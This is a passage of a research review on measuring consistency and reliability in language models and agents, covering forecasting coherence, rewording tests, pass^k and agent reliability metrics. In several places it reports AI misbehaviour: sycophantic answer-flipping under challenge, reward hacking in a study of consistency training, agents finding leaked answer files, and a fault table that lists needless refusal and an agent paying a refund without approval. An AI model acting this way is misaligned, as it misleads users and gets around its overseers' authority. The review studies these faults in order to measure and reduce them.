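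Better models may also simply be better at both tasks. The models' error rate on college-level MMLU questions correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Arbitrage averaged over all ten checks had slightly stronger correlations, at 0.62 and 0.49. The second measure's were stronger still, at 0.85 and 0.66, so consistency does seem to add information to a general test of ability.

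The forecaster that always answers 0.5 shows why the checks differ so much. It uses no information about the events, yet it passes seven of the ten checks. It passes the negation check, for example, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, while its forecast for both events together is 0.5. On the news questions, the three checks it fails have the three highest correlations with accuracy. This makes sense because a check that can be passed without any information is unlikely to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The pattern is weaker on the website questions, where the But check has a correlation of only 0.20.

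Adding checks cannot close this gap completely. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. ("Dutch book" is the traditional name for a set of bets that wins whatever happens.)

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 more recent models on forecasts of next-day stock returns. For each of 100 cases, they divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be made from those ranges. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighboring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined, about 0.033 more than their sum. Equal bets on the three forecasts would guarantee a profit of a third of that difference, or 0.011 per unit staked.

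This measure is the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a change is the largest move in any single forecast. Unlike Paleka and colleagues' version, it therefore gives the same score, 0.05, to the pair 0.5 and 0.6 and the pair 0.89 and 0.01.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. These results from newer models support Paleka and colleagues' finding, although they cover one narrow kind of forecast, and some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Andrews and Sarkar also haven't shown that the ranking would hold with a different prompt.

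The coherence of GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts depended heavily on the prompt. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made them significantly less coherent, and some irrelevant remarks raised the profit about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in a single query brought the profit almost to zero. The model can evidently reconcile the numbers when they appear together, but people who ask separate questions don't get that benefit. Repeating the questions would have revealed almost none of the incoherence, because 95% of answers were identical in all five runs.

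Both measures can be computed before the outcome is known. Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts of returns ten years ahead, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that will be settled by 2028.

### Rewording in recent models

Accuracy can stay almost the same under rewording while many individual answers change. If a new wording turns 10 right answers out of 100 into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern for 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but models switched between right and wrong answers on up to about 23% of questions. Models often got at least one paraphrase right, and Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but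 retrieve it unreliably. That is plausible, but more attempts also mean more chances of a lucky guess.

The same thing happens with medical images. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers without any detectable change in accuracy. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would not know that a pathologist's wording could change the answer.

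Models handle changes to a question's style better than changes to its logic. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but scored only 60.3% for consistency across their reformulations. Putting a sentence into the passive voice did little harm, while the worst logical rewrite scored 26 points lower. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's consistency to 85.4%, while the larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without it. When the evaluation left out questions that depend on words such as "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 97.7%, so most of its remaining inconsistency came from those questions.

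The relationship between a model's consistency and its accuracy depends partly on its size. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and paraphrase consistency among larger models but −0.51 among smaller ones, probably because some small models repeat the same answer, often a wrong one, however the question is worded. A buyer who picked the most consistent of several small models might therefore get one of the least accurate. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models were less consistent with some logical rules, but cautions that this does not make them worse at reasoning overall.

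A paraphrase test is reliable only if the paraphrases keep the original meaning. One of Fluri and colleagues' examples asks whether the Cavendish banana's share of world exports will fall below 50% "by 2035", and its paraphrase says "before 2035". Some readers would count a fall in June 2035 under the first wording but not the second, so a careful forecaster could reasonably give slightly different answers. Fluri and colleagues checked their paraphrases by hand but admit that some faulty ones may remain.

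Faulty paraphrases make a good model look inconsistent. If 5% of the rewordings change the right answer, a perfect model will change its answer on 5% of the questions. That could explain a mismatch rate of 6% but not one of 23%. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a model to find wordings that cause errors, counts a failure only when the reworded question is judged to mean the same as the original. This safeguard matters more in a deliberate search, because changing the meaning of a question is the easiest way to change a model's answer. Testers should also send the original wording more than once, since some answers would change even without rewording.

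### Before, after and north of

Models contradict themselves even about simple relations. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to compare pairs of historical figures, works of art and American places, such as which of two people came first. If a model puts Wace before Hugh Primas, Hugh Primas before a third poet, and the third poet before Wace, the answers form a loop, so at least one is wrong.

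Twenty names make 190 pairs. Lin and colleagues arranged the names in the best order they could find to fit each model's answers, then calculated the share of answers that contradicted that order. For ancient figures, the share was 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% for GPT-4o and 14.7% for o4-mini. For recent figures, where the models are presumably more accurate on dates, the shares were 1.1%, 1.1% and 3.7%, respectively. Most of the small models did far worse. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the true minimum shares may be somewhat lower.

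A model that got the order of events backwards in every answer would still get a perfect consistency score of zero, because a reversed timeline contains no loops. Lin and colleagues make a similar point with an imaginary model that places every country at the North Pole. They therefore treat agreement with reality as a separate requirement, which has to be tested against known answers.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

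Users often question an answer without offering any new information. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, replying "Are you sure?" often made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. But a count of changes cannot show whether a model is unreliable, because a model that never changes its answers may be keeping correct ones or wrong ones.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) of TELUS Digital, a technology services company, separated the two by grading answers before and after a challenge. They gave four models 200 reasoning and math questions with known answers, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of right answers that each model dropped and the percentage of wrong answers that it corrected, both calculated from the paper's counts.

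| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": right answers dropped | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers dropped | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 (1%) | 7 (23%) | 14 (8%) | 11 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 (54%) | 6 (9%) | 30 (23%) | 11 (16%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 (7%) | 10 (14%) | 93 (71%) | 11 (16%) |
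| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

A stubborn model would have zeros in each of the last four columns. A justifiably firm model would drop few right answers and correct many wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to that, though it had only 31 errors to correct. GPT-5.2 changed its answers more often after mild doubt than after flat contradiction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, so testing one kind of challenge can't substitute for testing the other. When told "You are wrong!", both of these models dropped a larger share of their right answers than they corrected of their wrong ones.

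Pressure may not explain all of the changes, because models can change their answers when someone just asks again, and Saadat and Nemzer did not include a neutral second request for comparison. The remark "You are wrong!" carried no information in this test, though giving way to it can be sensible when the people who say it usually know the answer.

The counts are more useful than Saadat and Nemzer's summary scores. Their robustness score, from 0 to 100, is the average accuracy of the first and second answers. GPT-5.2 scored 50 when the follow-up was "Are you sure?", but a model that got half the questions right and never changed an answer would also score 50.

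Their confidence score has a different flaw because it rewards exaggeration, as a Brier score would without the squaring. It adds a model's stated confidence (from 1 to 100) when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13,795, but would have scored 13,800 by stating a confidence of 100 for all 200 answers.

### Making models more consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether removing inconsistencies from a model's forecasts would also reduce its errors. Their ArbitrageForecaster, which requires no training, asks a model several linked questions, calculates the values to which a bettor would move the forecasts, and returns those values instead. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, this made forecasts more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve consistency on other checks or lower the Brier score.

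This is unsurprising. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.3, the correction moves the first forecast to about 0.82. That improves the forecast if the event is unlikely and makes it worse if the event is almost certain, and the correction contains no information about which is the case.

Training on real outcomes instead rewards accuracy, without directly rewarding consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B this way and then applied Paleka and colleagues' checks. Arbitrage fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the And check, but rose by 46% on the negation check. Learning to forecast better seems to make a model more coherent, though not on every check.

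Training models directly for consistency can improve their scores. In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026), training on the logical structure of problems cut a small Llama model's inconsistency from above 30% to around 15% under two reinforcement learning methods. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that small models trained on paraphrases became about as consistent as larger ones.

Gains in truthfulness are harder to find. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared four training methods meant to stop models from flattering users or obeying harmful requests. Accuracy on three general benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, stayed about the same. This should reassure developers worried about side effects, but it is not evidence that consistency made the models more truthful.

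A model can also earn the reward without improving its judgment. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained models that judge a case against a set of rules, so that their verdict on the whole set would fit their verdicts on single rules. Qwen3-8B became far more consistent but began answering "yes" to the whole set nearly every time. A larger Gemma model trained the same way did not do this.

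*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. Penalizing a model during training for forecasts that a bettor could exploit removed nearly all the incoherence and raised its accuracy on facts above that of a control model. However, the gain in accuracy can't be credited to consistency alone, because the training also included a Brier-score term, which rewards accurate probabilities. That term alone cut the typical negation error from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the betting penalty cut it to 0.0015. According to the paper, larger models may also look more coherent partly because they give extreme probabilities to everything.

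Consistency can favor the truth only when combined with another source of information. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) labels statements as true or false without human answers. One example has two pairs of opposites, such as "lying is more harmless than honesty" and its reverse. Logic requires only that exactly one statement in each pair be true, which leaves four possible labelings. The method chooses among them by how well a pre-trained model can predict each label from the others. The information that separates true from false therefore comes from what the model learned in pre-training, including any misconceptions.

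Consistency training can entrench a bad habit for the same reason. In bias-augmented consistency training, a developer records the model's answer to a plain question, then trains it to give that answer when the prompt also contains a distraction, such as the user's mistaken opinion. The method therefore relies on the plain answer being good. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) used it to make models less likely to flatter users and harder to trick into harmful replies.

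In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. One fault was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Another was sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. One method, which makes the model's internal activations match whether or not a distraction is present, reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by 55 percentage points on average. It reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20 runs, and the average rate rose by 19 points.

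Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each fault is. Reward hacks varied widely between replies, so training had no steady pattern to reinforce, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of praise and agreement. This explanation is incomplete, because training models on their own unselected answers also reduced reward hacking somewhat. But that simpler training did not increase sycophancy, which suggests that the consistency methods caused the increase.

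The faults in these experiments were artificial, and ordinary post-training offered some protection. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the base Llama 3.1 models but barely changed it in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

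## How is consistency measured when the model acts as an agent?

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's chosen actions and feeds the results back to it until the task ends. To move a customer to an earlier flight, an airline's agent might look up the booking, check the fare rules, search for seats, ask the customer to confirm, and change the booking. If the agent runs the same request again, it may reach a different outcome, such as booking the wrong flight. It may also follow a different path (or trajectory) by taking its steps in another order, or use a different amount of resources. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a data-analysis agent uses 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, and 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request.

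Small differences can grow during a run because each action affects what the model reads next. In an expense-reimbursement task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs. The agent's environment can also differ between runs, for instance if a web page changes. To rule that out, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call.

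### Success at least once and success every time

Evaluators summarize repeated runs with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of completing a task and its runs are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

In the earlier example, System A always solves the same 80% of tasks, so it scores 80% on both pass@5 and pass^5. System B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass@5 is over 99.9% but its pass^5 is only 33%. Pass@k is the relevant measure for a programmer who can test five versions of a patch and needs only one to work, while pass^k is relevant for an airline whose agent must handle the same request correctly for five customers.

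The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports that GPT-4o completed 60% of its tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the eight-run figure would be below 2%, and if the agent always solved the same tasks, it would still be 60%. GPT-4o therefore solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

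A newer model shows a similar gap. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests models on planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 of 107 tasks at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only 1 in all three runs.

If c of m runs succeed, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five qualify, or 22%. Raising the observed 80% success rate to the fifth power gives 33%, which is too high on average because a lucky set of runs raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

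### How many runs a comparison needs

An agent's total score can be steady while its results on individual tasks vary. An agent that fails at random 20% of the time will score within about two percentage points of 80% in most runs of a 500-task test, but nobody can predict which tasks it will fail. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) found standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6 across three full runs, and the models kept their ranks. Scores this stable are useful for ranking models, but they don't show whether a model that completes a user's request once will complete it again.

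When the total score varies very little between runs, it can also indicate how consistent the results on single tasks are. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature zero, with scores that were all close to 78% and spanned 0.84 points. If every question had a 78% chance of success in each run, six runs would typically span about 2.7 points, so most questions probably had the same result each time.

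Small differences between agents take many runs to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that evaluators often report success rates from a single run.

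Which of two agents scores higher can also change from run to run. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose system failures. With a weaker model, Luna, the coding agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs, while a simpler database agent scored between 66% and 71%, so a comparison based on one run of each could favor either agent. With a stronger model, Sol, Codex's scores ranged only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

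### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics that all run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in the shares of each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edits needed to turn one run into another, divided by the longer run's length |
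| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average standard deviation of cost, time and similar quantities, each divided by its mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when formats or tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded requests, divided by normal accuracy |
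| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − ECE |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks where it breaks one |

Suppose one run looks up a booking, checks the rules, asks the customer and pays a refund. Another run takes the same steps but checks the rules first. Both runs contain the same actions, so the score for the mix of actions is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions out of four steps, so the score for the order is 0.5. If the agent's cost averages $2 with a standard deviation of $1, and its use of other resources varies by the same proportion, its resource score is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

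The three robustness ratios are capped at 1, so an agent that does better on reworded requests than on the originals gets no extra credit. The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. The predictability score uses only the Brier metric. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare severe failures.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions may require browsing the web, reading files or running code, and they used the 165 questions in its validation set. From τ-bench, they used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

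Each agent ran every task five times, then again with five paraphrases, with altered data formats, and with injected faults. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases to resemble hurried typing, with abbreviations and mistakes. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Some of these changes were less demanding than they sound. A GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of its paraphrases mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. The fault test makes 20% of tool calls fail at first, but the published pseudocode then retries each failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 10.5% of these cases, so only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that the agent has to handle.

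### The correction to outcome consistency

The study's preprint used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, and four readers independently reported the error. Princeton University's earlier documentation gives the old score for a task as 1 − s² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of runs that succeeded and s² is the variance of the outcomes, calculated by dividing by one less than the number of runs. With four successes in five runs, s² is 0.20 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the formula gives −0.25, which the program raised to 0.

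| Successful runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corrected score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

The old formula gave a task with four successes in five runs the same consistency score as a task with three. In effect, it measured the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. That is a legitimate statistic, but it is not the smooth scale its designers wanted.

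Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public results page, attributes the problem to how the variance was calculated, but that explanation is incomplete. Dividing by the full number of runs makes the variance exactly p(1 − p), so the old formula would still give 0 whenever the runs disagreed. The correction works because it also replaces the formula's denominator with 0.25, the largest variance that pass-or-fail results can have. The score then becomes 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

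The corrected score is still too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because four or five of the outcomes often match by chance.

An agent that fails a task on every run gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, even if its wrong answers differ, because the metric compares grades rather than answers. While fixing GAIA's scaffold, the Princeton group found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an .xlsx spreadsheet, which would count as perfect outcome consistency on those tasks.

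The group also stopped agents from finding the right answers in a file they had been able to open and on public websites. An agent that looks up the answer in every run will seem both accurate and consistent.

### What the 15 models showed

Rabanser and colleagues found only modest outcome consistency, and newer models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents were better at repeating the mix of actions than their order. In the current tracker, scores for the mix range from 0.77 to 0.90 and scores for the order from 0.58 to 0.78. The definitions explain part of this gap, because reordering the actions affects only the order score, while substituting a different kind of action usually affects both.

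Resource scores range from 0.68 to 0.81. For a single task, a score of 0.68 would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the average resource use, and 0.81 to roughly 20%. Resource use became less predictable on harder GAIA tasks, where Claude and Gemini models took many more actions.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more. But a weak model can also score well on consistency by failing every time. Temperature settings may contribute too, since the reasoning models ran at their providers' defaults while the others ran at zero.

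Most agents coped well with faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Most of the leading models handled paraphrases well on τ-bench, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does limited damage on τ-bench because the benchmark allows few valid sequences of actions. On GAIA, a misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

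Newer models, especially the Claude models, were generally better calibrated, but their confidence scores were often no better at distinguishing tasks they solved from tasks they failed. This discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. The improvement on τ-bench started from a low base, and for most models on that benchmark, dropping the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than dropping answers at random. The τ-bench discrimination figures also depend on very few failures, because there were only 26 tasks and some were solved every time.

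Faulty answer keys distort some metrics more than others. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose for all agents and predictability rose for nearly all. Wrong keys can lower predictability because an agent that confidently solves a task then looks overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. This makes sense for outcome consistency, because an agent that acts correctly in all five runs scores 1 whether all five are marked right or all five are marked wrong.

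### Do the metrics measure more than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. A review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, doubted that the metrics were independent of one another. PREreview's reviewer asked for a correlation analysis, since an average would count related properties twice. The 15 rows of the tracker make it possible to test the relationship with accuracy. These are the correlations across agents:

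| Score | Range | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.69 to 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Predictability | 0.43 to 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency, all parts | 0.69 to 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 to 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Robustness | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.31 |

In practice, overall reliability is therefore strongly related to accuracy, mainly because predictability varies the most and follows accuracy closely. An agent can get a good Brier score for predictability simply by succeeding often, even if it cannot tell which tasks it will fail.

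Outcome consistency also depends nonlinearly on accuracy. An agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)². This minimum is high for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, because their outcomes have little room to vary. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can still differ on the separate metrics. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% have outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.67. Two others, with accuracies of 27.6% and 27.9%, have predictability scores of 0.59 and 0.46. A buyer who already knows an agent's accuracy will learn more from these metrics than from the overall score.

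The dependence on accuracy also weakens the study's main claim that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability and accuracy have no common unit, and robustness had little room to rise because the lowest score was already 0.84. A comparison within one metric is easier to interpret. On GAIA, Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, although all the newly added models were noticeably more accurate.

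### Objections and caveats

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept it only for perfectly accurate models, and they expect agents to remain far from perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Agents with the same accuracy can also fail in different ways, as the pairs in the tracker do.

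Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use. An agent that tries different routes may also get around an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. This is reasonable for a single buyer, but it means no overall ranking suits everyone. An auditor who must trace how an agent reached each decision might give great weight to a repeatable path, while someone who only wants a correct spreadsheet could ignore it.

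They also acknowledge that each benchmark used only one scaffold, so another might change the results. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, replacing a single prompt to Luna with an agent that could look up further data raised the share of cases solved at least once by 10 to 11 points. The share solved in some passes but not others stayed similar, so the results were not much steadier.

Another caveat is that the study used temperature zero, which removes deliberate sampling. If an agent needs a higher temperature for its best accuracy, the study may overestimate its reliability at that temperature. Mehta's small test with 20 questions found little sign of such a trade-off between accuracy and consistency. Each of four models varied in accuracy by no more than two points across temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. All four took more varied paths at 0.7 than at 0, though the increase was slight for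 GPT-5.

### Agents that disagree with themselves

Measuring outcome consistency requires graded runs, so Mehta tested whether agreement between runs could help identify likely failures without grading. The agents answered 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several texts. For each question, they could search a set of ten paragraphs, open a paragraph, or give a final answer. Four models each ran every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs.

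The table compares questions where a model took at most two different paths in ten runs with questions where it took at least four. The last two columns show the results of answering only when three runs gave the same answer.

| Model | Right, at most two paths | Right, at least four paths | Right, one run | Right, three runs agree | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
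| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to answer than for choosing an answer. Voting over three runs raised accuracy by no more than 2 points, while answering only when all three agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini. Mehta suggests that an early wrong action sets an agent on the wrong course, so the same errors recur across runs and voting does not remove them.

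Gemini's results show why it is worth measuring paths as well as answers. Agreement among its answers hardly helped predict its failures, but the number of different paths predicted them with an AUROC of 0.775, the best result for any of the four models. Anyone who can see an agent's log of actions can count its paths without token probabilities or a grader.

Agreement between runs also worked better than the agents' stated confidence. On 100 questions, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.74 for the three models tested, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence. This differs from Wang and Zhang's results on single questions, where GPT-5-mini's stated confidence did better than the sampling methods. The models and prompts also differ, so the contrast can't be attributed to the use of agents alone.

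Question difficulty explains much of the link between varied paths and errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of paths and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and about zero for Claude. Varied paths may still help a user recognize a hard question, but for most of these models they indicate little beyond that.

Consistency was a poor guide to correctness on the 36 hardest questions. In 61 cases, a model took at most two paths on one of these questions, and the automatic grader marked its majority answer wrong in 52 of those cases. About 30% of the 52 were grading mismatches, such as "Pasek and Paul" marked wrong because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors, or roughly 60% of the consistent cases.

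That figure needs context. Mehta defined hard questions as those on which the models averaged below 40%, so most answers to them had to be wrong, whether or not the paths varied. Under a more lenient grading rule, consistent cases were more accurate than inconsistent ones for all four models, by 9 to 16 points. Consistency was therefore a weak sign of correctness on hard questions, but consistent answers were still far from safe to use.

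Claude's paths were consistent across runs for 61% of its errors, compared with 25% for Llama. Claude made fewer errors than Llama, but repeating a run would therefore expose a smaller share of them.

### Testing whether a change affects the path

An agent's path may change after a request is reworded simply because its paths always vary. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose a test that separates the two effects. The tester runs the original and the altered task several times each and calculates

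D = S(original) + S(altered) − 2 × S(between)

The first two terms are the average similarity among runs of each version, and the last is the average similarity between runs of different versions. If all three averages are 0.7, D is 0, so the change had no visible effect even though the runs vary. If the similarity between versions falls to 0.5, D is 0.4. Dividing the average of D over many tasks by its standard error shows whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

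Their test for outputs is less useful. It starts from the hypothesis that an agent is perfectly consistent, meaning every pair of its outputs matches. One mismatch disproves this without any statistics, and if there are no mismatches, the test statistic is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Testing whether consistency exceeds a chosen minimum, such as 95%, would be more practical.

Raj and colleagues measured output consistency as the share of pairs of runs that both passed or both failed. This gives higher numbers than the Princeton metric. An agent with an 80% chance of success scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on the pairwise measure and 0.36 on the Princeton metric, and an agent with a 50% chance scores 0.5 and 0, respectively. The 0.75 to 0.90 that Raj and colleagues report for reworded prompts therefore corresponds to roughly 0.5 to 0.8 on the Princeton scale.

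They tested GPT-5-mini in Codex and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, an open-source agent, on software repair, data transformation and function calls. Changing the task's environment hurt performance more than rewording the task. Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 0.1% when function calls had to use XML instead of JSON (both are common formats for structured data). It produced malformed XML for calls it could write correctly in JSON. Repeating the task in one format would not have revealed this weakness, because an agent that fails every XML run still counts as consistent.

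Another change moved the description of a software bug from the prompt into a mock issue tracker that the agent had to query. Kimi-K2's accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 25% under this change. Its mix of actions remained similar (0.93), but their order did not (0.55). Raj and colleagues see this as a weakness in ordering actions, but some of the difference is unavoidable, since even a perfect agent would need an extra step to fetch the description. A different sequence of actions is evidence of a fault only if the original sequence would still have worked.

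The timing of a difference between runs also matters. Agents often explore at the start, so Raj and colleagues tried giving more weight to differences near the end, when an agent should have settled on a solution. After they shuffled the column headers in the data tasks, this weighting raised Codex's order score from 0.65 to 0.71, because its runs differed mainly at the start. It lowered OpenHands's score from 0.43 to 0.38, which suggests that OpenHands needs a check on its later steps.

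All these path scores depend on how finely the tester describes an action. Raj and colleagues found runs that called the same tool with the same main arguments but differed in an optional setting, a difference their metrics missed. The problem is worse for a coding agent that does everything through a command line. If the log records each step only as "run command", listing a folder and deleting it count as the same action.

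## How are safety and trustworthiness scored?

Trustworthiness is too broad for a single test, so benchmark designers split it into parts. HELM (Stanford, 2022) scored language models on seven properties, including accuracy, calibration, fairness and toxicity. DecodingTrust (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight properties. GPT-4 did better on ordinary tests but was easier to mislead with prompts written to get around its safeguards, perhaps because it followed instructions more closely. TrustLLM (2024) tested 16 models on six properties.

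Current benchmarks divide trustworthiness differently, but between them they mostly count six kinds of fault.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent |
| Needless refusal | It won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program |
| Factual error | It invents a court case |
| Bias | It assumes that the nurse in a story is a woman |
| Privacy leak | It reveals a private person's home address |
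| Breach of instructions or authority | An agent pays a refund that needed a manager's approval |

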